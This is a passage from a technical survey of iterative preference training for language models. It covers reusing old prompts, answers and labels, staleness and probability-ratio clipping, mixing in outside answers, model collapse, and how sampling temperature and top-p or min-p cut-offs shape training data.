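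Prompts are the easiest part of the data to reuse, because they do not depend on the policy. Jiao and colleagues split one collection of about 790,000 mathematics problems into parts and used around 160,000 per round. Their second collection had only 300,000 problems, so the researchers used all of it in every round, collected new solutions each time, and stopped when results no longer improved much.

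A reused prompt still needs new answers and new labels, and both take a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reduce this computation by selecting which prompts to use. Their method, DOTA, groups similar prompts, generates pairs of answers for a few prompts from each group, and computes log π(rejected) − log π(chosen) for each pair. A high value means that the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. DOTA then takes most new prompts from groups with high values, and some from groups it has rarely sampled. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut computation to about a third, with comparable results.

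Reusing old answers avoids generating new ones, and reusing old labels avoids more judging, which matters most when the labels came from people. Old labels also remain useful after new ones are collected. When Nie and colleagues added later batches of comparisons to a reward model's training data, its accuracy on earlier batches did not noticeably improve, which suggests that each batch held different information. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds are also harder for a policy to exploit.

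Storing the old policy's probabilities takes little space, one number per token, and means the developer doesn't have to run that policy again. Reinforcement learning requires these probabilities to correct for an answer having come from an older policy.

### How much to keep

The simplest choice is to train only on the latest round. Pang and colleagues did this and said that including earlier pairs might have helped, but they did not test it. Xiong and colleagues instead added each round's pairs to the existing dataset to cover a wider range of answers, as *SIRI* (2025) describes. If every round adds the same number of pairs, the newest pairs make up half of the data in round two but only a tenth in round ten, and each round takes longer than the last. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds stops the training time from growing, and the developer can choose what share of the sample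 is new.

Reinforcement learning often uses a replay buffer, a store that training draws from while new answers keep arriving. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a buffer in which each entry holds a whole exchange, its token probabilities, its reward, the step at which it was collected and a priority. The priority falls with age, and when the buffer is full, the entry with the lowest priority is removed. *ReFlow* (2026) instead makes only answers from the most recent δ steps available, and it filters used answers before returning any to the buffer.

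A developer can also keep old answers and have the current labeller score them again. Rescoring takes one pass of the reward model per answer and no generation. It puts old and new answers on the same scale, so they can be paired.

More frequent rounds reduce the need for old data. *AIPO* (2024) held the total number of preference pairs constant and varied how many were generated per round. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave a higher peak score and steadier training. It settled on 20,000 pairs per round rather than fewer, because frequent switches between generation and training make the process less efficient.

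### Staleness and the probability ratio

An answer is stale if the policy has changed since writing it. Researchers often count staleness in updates, but an update can be large or small. The probability ratio measures the change for a particular answer:

ratio(x, y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π is the current policy and μ is the policy that generated the answer. A ratio of 1 means both policies are equally likely to generate it.

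The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes compound. If each token becomes 2% more probable, the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one is 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7, for 100 tokens and about 20,000 for 500 tokens. Increases and decreases in token probabilities partly cancel, but training tends to push the tokens of a rewarded answer in the same direction.

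Reinforcement learning has to estimate an average over the answers that the current policy would write. Old answers can supply it if each one counts in proportion to its ratio:

average of f(y) over π = average of ratio(x, y) × f(y) over μ

This reweighting is exact with unlimited data, provided that μ gives a nonzero probability to every answer π can produce. With a limited sample, a few answers can get most of the weight. For example, if one of ten old answers has a ratio of 7 and the other nine have a ratio of 1/3, the average ratio is 1, as it should be, but the first answer has 70% of the weight.

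PPO and GRPO therefore take a ratio for each token and clip it, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a well-rewarded answer has become more than 1.2 times as probable, that answer no longer raises its probability. Clipping makes the estimate less exact but much steadier. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) takes one ratio for the whole answer, corrects it for length, and then clips the result. The length correction turns the factor of 7 back into 1.02.

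*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) directly tests training on stale answers, using a model of about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics. Each batch of 256 answers supplied 32 consecutive updates, so the last answers were about 32 updates old when training reached them. With fresh answers, the model solved 52.6% of problems. With stale answers, it solved 52.1% to 53.8% using clipped per-token or per-answer ratios, and 46.3% to 49.1% using unclipped ratios or no correction. On one of the two random seeds, unclipped ratios did worse than no correction.

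Clipping does not always prevent stale data from harming training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over 1,600 updates, and average accuracy was lower at 16 than at 4 for all three algorithms tested. In *BAPO* (2025), GRPO was less stable with staler data, and the variety of the policy's choices shrank faster. The safe age of an answer therefore depends on the model and the set-up, and the software can change the result as well. In *Probe the Harness* (2026), four parts of the test set-up, including which old policy the code used in the ratio, changed either the outcome of a comparison or its meaning. Answers can also become stale without deliberate reuse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that when generation and training run at the same time, the policy changes while an answer is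 still being written or waiting to be used.

Choosing which answers to replay seems to matter as well. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), simple replay brought no consistent gain. Prioritising answers by their advantage, which is an answer's score minus the average of its group, raised accuracy, but the gain was small for the added complexity. With a 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of training tokens, average accuracy was 0.75 points higher than without replay, although the model had seen 14% fewer prompts.

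### What DPO learns from old pairs

DPO does not use the probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the answer, so a developer can compute its loss on preference pairs from any round. Old pairs therefore do not cause the sudden instability that large ratios cause in reinforcement learning.

Preference pairs from earlier rounds can become useless or harmful as the policy changes. If the policy has stopped making a certain mistake, lowering the probability of an old answer that contains it changes nothing in practice. Mistakes that the policy has picked up since then do not appear in the old pairs. The chosen answer in an old pair was only better than the rejected one. It may be worse than what the policy now usually writes, in which case raising its probability makes the policy worse.

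The choice of reference model also affects how strongly old pairs influence training. DPO weights each pair by σ(implicit score of rejected − implicit score of chosen). Once the chosen answer leads by 3, the weight is about 5%, so a pair that the policy has learned has little further effect. Many developers, including Jiao and colleagues, replace the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round, which resets every implicit score to zero and every pair's weight to 50%. An old pair with a lead of 3 then gets about ten times the weight it had at the end of the previous round, although the policy has already learned it.

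### Mixing in other models' answers

Most experiments on mixing combine the policy's current answers with a public dataset of answers from other models, rather than with the policy's own old answers. Old answers and other models' answers are both off-policy, but a dataset from many models is more varied and may contain better answers than the policy can write.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy answers with everything else held equal. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, with one pass of DPO. The prompts and off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, and the on-policy answers came from the starting model. The same reward model, Skywork, labelled both kinds. Neither kind was clearly better overall, but an equal mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

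| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Dataset answers only | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| Own answers only | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Equal mixture | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The mixture again did best for both models with a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Training on a mixture needs only half as many new answers as fully on-policy training. Results improved further when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and mixed them with an equal amount of on-policy data.

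The results differed by task, which the overall scores don't show. For Llama, on-policy answers beat dataset answers by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on programming, but lost by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. One plausible reason is that a policy learns more from correcting its own reasoning errors, while open-ended requests have many good answers, so training on answers from several authors helps. Each category contains only some of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

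Variety alone does not explain the gain. When Li and Khashabi prompted Llama for varied answers and trained it on them, its win rate was 21.4%, below the starting model's. The varied answers also scored lower on the Skywork reward model.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference pairs should combine a model's own answers with those of other models. For each prompt, it collected four answers from the same Tulu model and four from other models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded them from 0 to 9. Pairing one of Tulu's answers with each of the four from other models gave the trained model an average score 2.6 points higher than using only Tulu's answers, and 1.4 points higher than using only the other models' answers. Adding this mixing to a recipe that already selected high-scoring pairs with moderate score gaps raised the average by only 0.65 points.

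A second experiment kept the half-and-half mixture but let the source of an answer determine its label. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either source may be chosen | 29.4 |
| Own answer always chosen | 23.4 |
| Other model's answer always chosen | 15.9 |

The starting model averages 16.9 on the same three benchmarks, so the last arrangement made it slightly worse. He and colleagues think the policy learned a shortcut. If every rejected answer is in the policy's own style, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make that style less probable, regardless of the answer's quality.

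The same could happen with old answers that the current labeller has scored again. If the policy has improved, the best answer to a prompt will usually be new and the worst old. Pairing them teaches the policy to recognise which round an answer came from. Limiting how often the round predicts the label should help, although He and colleagues tested different models, not different rounds.

### Why the starting model matters

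Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models for two rounds and tried every order of dataset answers and each model's own answers. The dataset was again UltraFeedback. PairRM, an openly available model that compares two answers, labelled all the pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates.

| Round 1, round 2 | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Pythia 6.9B |
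|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Dataset, dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Dataset, own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Own, dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Own, own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.2% |

Llama did best when it learned from its own answers throughout. Zephyr did best when it learned from the dataset first and then from its own answers. The three weaker models gained more from the dataset in both rounds, although the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are small enough to be noise.

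Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes good answers, so it needs varied ones from elsewhere. Once it can write good answers, high-quality pairs help it more. To separate the effect of quality from that of who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on Llama's answers, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset's. After Zephyr had trained on the dataset for one round, Llama's answers raised its win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more dataset answers and 12.5 for Zephyr's own.

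They also propose a test for choosing the source. The labeller compares the policy's answers with the dataset's answers to the same prompts, and the developer uses whichever source wins more often. The starting Llama model won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, which matches the first-round results. After a round of training on the dataset, Zephyr won 66%, and its own answers became the better source, as the test predicted. The test failed once in the main experiments. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58%, but the dataset still helped it more.

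This test may also explain why the two studies disagree about Llama. Sun and colleagues found Llama's own answers far better than UltraFeedback's, while Li and Khashabi found the two about equal for the slightly newer Llama 3.1. In the second study, Skywork gave Llama's own answers an average score of −9.4 and the mixture −3.4, so the dataset answers must have scored much higher. PairRM ranked dataset answers below Llama's more often than not. Whether old or outside answers are worth keeping therefore depends on the labeller as well as the policy.

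### Replay with resets

Training repeatedly on the same data risks overfitting. In *Sample-Efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on its first batch of pairs and then continued training normally. The model's mathematics scores never recovered. A policy that overfits early also generates worse answers, which are then used as training data in later rounds.

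Their method, LoRR, goes through each batch of prompts several times and tries to prevent this damage. Despite the name, it mostly replays prompts and not answers. On each pass the policy writes five new answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst. A growing share of pairs, up to half on the last pass, comes from the original dataset instead. Before each update, LoRR moves some of the weights halfway back to their starting values:

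new weights = 0.5 × current weights + 0.5 × starting weights

The loss also shifts gradually from pure DPO towards an equal blend of DPO and direct imitation of the chosen answer.

With three passes per batch, LoRR scored higher on average over six mathematics tests than either one pass of DPO or three ordinary rounds.

| Average over six tests | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
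| Starting model | 25.6% | 23.4% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 26.1% | 22.2% | 37.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 27.2% | 22.2% | 36.9% |
| DPO with LoRR | 28.4% | 23.7% | 38.0% |

These gains are fragile. One of the six tests has only 30 problems, so solving one more problem raises the average by more than half a point, and with Llama the lead over iterative DPO is 1.2 points. Two, three or five passes helped, but ten hurt even with the resets. Liu and colleagues tested the data mixture and the blended loss separately but did not run LoRR without the reset, so it is unclear how much the reset contributes.

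### Getting more from the old answers

Zhang and colleagues, who credited part of the benefit of rounds to the separate reward model, asked whether old answers could provide that benefit without any generation. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the original pairs and then has it score those same pairs again. DPO treats every chosen answer as certain to be better. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target probability:

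target = α + (1 − α) × p

Here p is the reward model's estimate that people would prefer the chosen answer, and α sets how much the original label counts. If p is 60% and α is 0.5, the target is 80%. Training then stops widening the gap between the two answers' implicit scores at about 1.4, whereas DPO would keep widening it. Pairs the reward model is unsure about therefore change the policy less than clear ones.

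In the controlled experiment, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and evaluated a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the starting model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers. "Flipped" is the share of original labels that the researchers reversed.

| Method | None flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
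| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but iterative DPO still scored almost five points higher in their results. Better labels on old answers therefore explain part of the benefit of running several rounds, and the rest probably comes from the new answers.

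Noisy labels reversed the ranking. Iterative DPO turns the reward model's estimates into firm labels and then generates more data from them, so a poor reward model does more damage with every round. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. Keeping answers from earlier rounds is safer when the labeller is unreliable.

### Model collapse

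Reusing generated data has a worse reputation in pretraining than in preference training. Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Each model sees only a finite sample of its predecessor's text, so rare words, facts and styles can drop out of the sample, and the next model cannot learn them. (In one of their additional runs, Sun and colleagues use the same term for a sudden drop in the score, which is a different problem.)

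Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that collapse is much less of a threat if generated data accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it. They proved this for a series of linear regressions, in which each model fits a line to noisy data and then generates the data for the next. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is 1/t of the total in round t and adds only 1/t² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. Experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules showed the same pattern.

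Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, ask whether a generator can still succeed when it cannot tell its own output from real data. They study a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known collection. The adversary reveals strings one at a time, and the generator must produce a string after each one. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also show the generator its own earlier strings, including invalid ones.

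Whether replay does harm depends on what success requires:

- If a fixed number of examples must be enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference. The generator can restrict its early output, ignore examples that match it, and succeed with the same number of examples as before.
- If the number may differ between languages, there are collections for which the generator succeeds without replay and fails with it.
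- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, replay is harmless for any collection that can be written as a list, but not for every larger collection.
- If the generator has to name a language in the collection whose strings are all valid, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

Ignoring examples that match earlier output resembles what developers do when they filter or watermark generated text. But a string that the generator produced may also be a genuine example, and ignoring it then throws away information. Racca and colleagues show that this loss sometimes makes success impossible. Their results concern what is possible against an adversary with unlimited generators and do not estimate how fast a real model would decline.

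### From training text to preference pairs

These results apply only partly to preference training. The models in collapse experiments usually learn to imitate all the text they receive. A preference pair also contains a rejected answer, which the policy learns to avoid, so bad output can be useful as long as the label is right. The prompts usually come from outside the loop, and each round normally continues from the previous policy, which keeps what it learned in pretraining. The developer also knows which answers the policy wrote, whereas the difficulty in the replay game is that an old output may not be valid. A labeller with outside information, such as an answer key, can determine whether it is.

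Iterative preference learning can also lose rare answers. Preference training tends to narrow what a policy writes, and a labeller can only choose among the answers the policy writes, so a kind of answer the policy has stopped writing cannot return through its own new pairs. Older pairs and other models' answers can bring it back, which is a reason to keep some of them even when fresh pairs bring larger immediate gains.

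The guarantee for accumulated data is weaker in iterative preference learning. It relies on the errors from different rounds being partly independent, so that they average out in a large pool. A reward model that overrates long answers does so in every round, so adding its labels to the pool enlarges the dataset without reducing that error.

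## How sampling temperature changes the data

Sampling temperature partly determines which answers a labeller can choose from. At a low temperature, the policy mostly repeats its most likely wording. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often, which produces both new answers and new mistakes. Changing the temperature requires no training, so developers adjust it freely, usually by trying a few values.

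### From logits to probabilities

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, after dividing each one by the temperature T:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, the result is the policy's own distribution. As T approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. As T grows, the distribution approaches uniform.

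Suppose that only three tokens are possible and their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 | Two draws coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 42% |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, which at T = 1 is 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.51. Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.9 times at T = 1.5.

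These differences compound over an answer. If an answer consisted of ten independent choices like this one, two answers would be identical 7% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 0.1% of the time at T = 1. In real text, most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost certain, so how often answers are identical depends more on the number of uncertain tokens than on length. A short factual answer may contain hardly any uncertain tokens, in which case even T = 1 produces many copies.

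### Too cold and too hot

Sampling at low temperature produces more identical answers, which cannot form a preference pair, and more nearly identical ones, whose scores are so close that the label is little better than random. When solutions are graded against an answer key, those sampled at low temperature tend to be all correct or all incorrect, which also leaves no pair. GRPO learns nothing from such a group either, because every solution's score equals the group average.

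*Macro* (2026) shows that the same sampling temperature can produce more varied answers from one model than from another. Each model wrote ten candidate rewrites per text at a temperature of 1.1, aiming to change a model's prediction about the text. DPO training used a text only if at least one candidate succeeded. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote an average of 8.1 distinct candidates for the texts that met this condition and 4.5 for those that did not. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model averaged 9.8 and 9.6. Qwen therefore repeated itself most on the texts that still needed a successful rewrite.

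High temperature is riskier than the three-token example suggests, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose one token is sensible and 50,000 others are poor, each with a logit 15 lower. The combined probability of the poor tokens is 1.5% at T = 1, 16% at T = 1.2 and 69% at T = 1.5. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single bad one can spoil the rest of the answer.

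*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) measured the effect of temperature on several models. Raising it to 1.0 still helped older language models but clearly hurt recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning. At 2.0, every model left most of its answers incomplete. Any labeller will reject such an answer in a preference pair, and the policy learns little from the comparison because it would almost never write such text at an ordinary temperature.

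### A better best answer

If a method keeps only the highest-scoring answer, a wider spread of scores can make up for a lower average. Suppose, for example, that scores are normally distributed, and that a higher temperature lowers their mean from 0 to −0.5 but raises their standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. The table gives the expected score of the best answer.

| Answers drawn | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
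|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.76 |

The higher temperature pulls ahead at about 13 answers. With fewer, the loss in average quality outweighs the gain in spread.

Experiments on mathematics problems show this crossover. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, measured how often at least one of N solutions was correct, for two 7-billion-parameter models. Lower temperatures did better when N was 1, and higher ones when N was above about 10. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found the same pattern with DPO-trained models and traced part of the benefit to fewer duplicate solutions. It also found that if the temperature was too high, quality fell so far that no number of samples made up for it.

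The best temperature also changes during training. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per prompt from two versions of the Llama 2 chat model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after RLHF, and recorded the highest reward-model score at each temperature. With 10 to 100 answers per prompt, the best temperature for the RLHF version was between 1.2 and 1.3. They concluded that RLHF rescales the temperature and that developers need to readjust it as the model changes.

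If training multiplied every gap between logits by 1.25, sampling at T = 1.25 would exactly restore the earlier distribution. Real training changes the gaps unevenly, and raising the temperature cannot bring back kinds of answer that the policy has almost stopped producing. The Llama 2 figure also does not necessarily apply to other models. In one comparison in *Diverse Preference Learning*, a DPO model sampled at T = 1.2 did far worse than all the alternatives. Touvron and colleagues also measured the proxy reward, and high reward-model scores are less trustworthy for unusual answers.

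### Harder rejected answers

Sampling at a lower temperature can make the rejected answer in a preference pair more useful for training. Jin and colleagues borrow the idea of "hard negatives" from search engine training, where the term means documents that look relevant but are not. In preference training, a hard negative is a rejected answer that the policy could easily have written. Wrong answers sampled at a low temperature are mostly hard negatives, because they are the policy's usual mistakes. Making them less probable changes what the policy writes more than suppressing mistakes that appear only at high temperature, which were already rare.

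They tested this on school mathematics with Mathstral, and the chosen answer was always a correct solution. The rejected answer was an answer to an unrelated prompt, an answer to a different mathematics problem, a wrong solution sampled at T = 1, or a wrong solution sampled at T = 0.7. The policy improved with each step down this list, so wrong solutions sampled at T = 0.7 gave the best result.

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues changed the temperature for the whole batch. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with three rounds of iterative DPO and evaluated it on AlpacaEval with an open Llama 3 model as the judge. Lowering the temperature to about 1 improved the results. Lowering it further made them worse, because the chosen and rejected answers became too similar to tell apart. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the best temperature was about 0.9.

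The turning point probably also depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2. For the same Mistral model, they chose 0.8, which is below the turning point in the DPO experiment. The best and worst of ten answers differ more than two random answers do, so a lower temperature may still leave a clear gap between them. But the main experiments also used a different loss, so the number of answers may not be the only reason a lower temperature worked.

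Few other published experiments vary only the temperature at which the policy generates preference pairs. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In this experiment, a stronger model writes the first four tokens of each answer, and the policy writes the rest. A reward model then picks the best and worst of five answers to form a pair, and one round of DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

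| Temperature | AlpacaEval win rate | Score gap | Consistency with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.9% | 0.0148 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 71.9% | 0.0153 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 72.4% | 0.0157 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 70.6% | 0.0162 | 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues measure consistency by dividing each token's probability by the chance that two draws at that point give the same token (the last column of the three-token table). They then take the geometric mean of these ratios over the answer. The policy's own answers usually score above 0.9, and answers from other models usually score below 0.6.

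The average score stayed at about 0.150 throughout, but a higher temperature widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers and made them less consistent with the policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the peak at 0.7 to the balance between these two effects. This explanation is plausible, but the win rates span only 1.8 points, and with 805 questions much of that difference could be noise. The experiment also covers a narrow range of temperatures.

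*Macro* tried temperatures of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 with two models. The number of distinct candidates rose steadily with temperature, while the share that succeeded changed by only a few points and in no consistent direction. For that task, a higher temperature gave the labeller more to choose from with little loss of quality. Together, these experiments support avoiding very low and very high temperatures, but they do not establish a best value that another developer could copy.

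### Answers that no longer follow the policy

An answer sampled at a temperature other than 1 is slightly off-policy even if the current policy wrote it a second ago. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes out the distribution that such answers follow:

P_T(y|x) = product over tokens of π_T(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here π_T is the token distribution after the logits are divided by T. The product equals π(y|x), the policy's probability for the answer, only when T = 1.

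A low sampling temperature sharpens the distribution over each next token, which differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. The most probable answer is the one that begins with B, at 40%, since each answer that begins with A has only 6%. Sampling at T = 0.5 lowers B to 31%, because it sharpens the first choice independently of what follows. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them would instead raise B to 82%. So a low temperature does not reliably produce the policy's most probable answers.

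In reinforcement learning, the mismatch appears in the probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the answer. If the developer samples the three tokens from the first example at T = 0.5 but computes the current policy's probabilities at T = 1, the ratios are 0.77, 2.1 and 5.7 before any training, all outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The developer can fix this by using the sampling temperature in both parts of the ratio. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared updates that used the sampling temperatures with updates that used a fixed one. Matching temperatures gave better results and steadier training, especially early on.

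*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports a similar result for on-policy distillation, a related method in which a small model writes answers and learns from the token probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to them. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using a temperature of 1 for both models gave better mathematics results than either using 0.8 for both or keeping the student at 1 and lowering the teacher to 0.2.

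DPO contains no such ratio, so it runs without visible problems on answers sampled at any temperature, but the temperature can still affect the policy that training produces. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy under the DPO loss is independent of how the answers were sampled only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they would then prefer A to C 99% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and DPO fits the most frequent pairs best. Temperature changes which pairs are frequent, and collecting more data at the same temperature does not remove the effect.

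### Several temperatures at once

A developer can sample the answers to each prompt at several temperatures instead of searching for one best value. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using automatically checked competition mathematics problems. Training at a single temperature worked well only below 1.4. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 kept pace with the fastest single temperature early in training and overtook it at step 95.

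They also combined samples at temperature 1.0 with samples at four temperatures that were far too high. When those four ranged from 1.8 to 2.1, the final accuracy matched the 56% reached with 1.0 alone. When they ranged from 2.8 to 3.1, it was 51%. The answers sampled at 1.0 were apparently enough to keep training effective, while most of the broken answers were marked as wrong using the answer key. A reward model might do worse because it can give broken answers high scores.

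*TGRL* (2026) shows that the temperatures in a mixture have to differ enough. Its experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on groups that combined answers sampled at 0.3 with answers sampled at a higher temperature, which varied between runs. A higher temperature of 1.2 gave the fastest early learning, and temperatures from 1.0 to 1.6 remained competitive for much of the run. Performance collapsed only when the higher temperature was too close to 0.3. Raising the higher temperature increased the training reward late in the run, but results on held-out tasks did not improve correspondingly, so the training reward was a poor guide to the best setting.

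Temperature can also vary within an answer. Zhuang and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature where the policy's next-token prediction was uncertain and at a lower one elsewhere. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 26.7%, compared with 23.1% at a constant temperature of 1.0 and 24.6% at a constant 1.2. But on the 2025 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 256 attempts was only 40.5%, compared with 51.7% at 1.0 and 53.3% at 1.2. They tested only models of about 1.5 billion parameters.

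For open-ended requests, *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) splits the answer into a short plan and the text that carries it out. In a test on instruction tuning with DPO, sampling the plan at a higher temperature than the text gave higher rewards than using one temperature for both at the same level of variety, with gains of more than 25% at some levels. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that randomness in single tokens does not systematically lead a model to try different overall approaches, a limit that varying the plan addresses. But on another benchmark, separate temperatures made no difference.

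The two answers in a pair can also be sampled at different temperatures. Xiong and colleagues note that the Llama 2 project varied both the temperature and the model version to make the compared answers differ. As with pairs from different models, the policy may then learn to recognise low-temperature text instead of better answers.

The temperature can also be changed during training. Zhuang and colleagues found that raising it by 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a steady increase, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps lowered accuracy, even though both stepped schedules rise at the same overall rate. They think the smaller, more frequent steps added uncertainty before the policy had learned from the previous increase. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to choose its own temperature at each point. On tasks with automatic checks, this gave better reasoning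 and more stable training than fixed or scheduled temperatures.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) offers a possible reason. It describes models trained with GRPO at temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and reports for each answer the temperature at which the model would have been most likely to write it. These temperatures generally differed from the one in use, and they clustered around different values for good and bad answers.

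### Top-p and min-p

Cut-offs remove the least likely tokens before the model draws one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 100%. In the three-token example with p = 0.9, it drops the third token at T = 1 because the first two add up to 91%. At T = 1.5, they add up to only 85%, so the third token stays. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, a higher temperature therefore lets more tokens through, and more of them are bad.

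Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. The choice between min-p and top-p matters most when there are many poor tokens. In the earlier example with 50,000 poor tokens, top-p at 0.9 would keep about 43,000 of them at T = 1.5, while min-p at 0.1 would remove them all.

Top-p works well enough when the poor tokens hold less of the probability. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used a fine-tuned model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets with top-p set to 0.9, and measured how closely the character sequences matched the originals. The score was worst at the lowest temperature, 0.5, peaked around 1.5 and became less stable at 2.0. According to the study, top-p kept the output usable at 1.5.

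Cut-offs also move the data further from the policy's own distribution. A removed token has zero probability, so answers that contain it never appear, and reweighting the remaining answers cannot correct for their absence.

### Temperature at deployment

A developer also sets a temperature for the finished model. That setting changes how the model turns its probabilities into text, but not the probabilities it has learned. It does not need to equal the temperature used to generate training data, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

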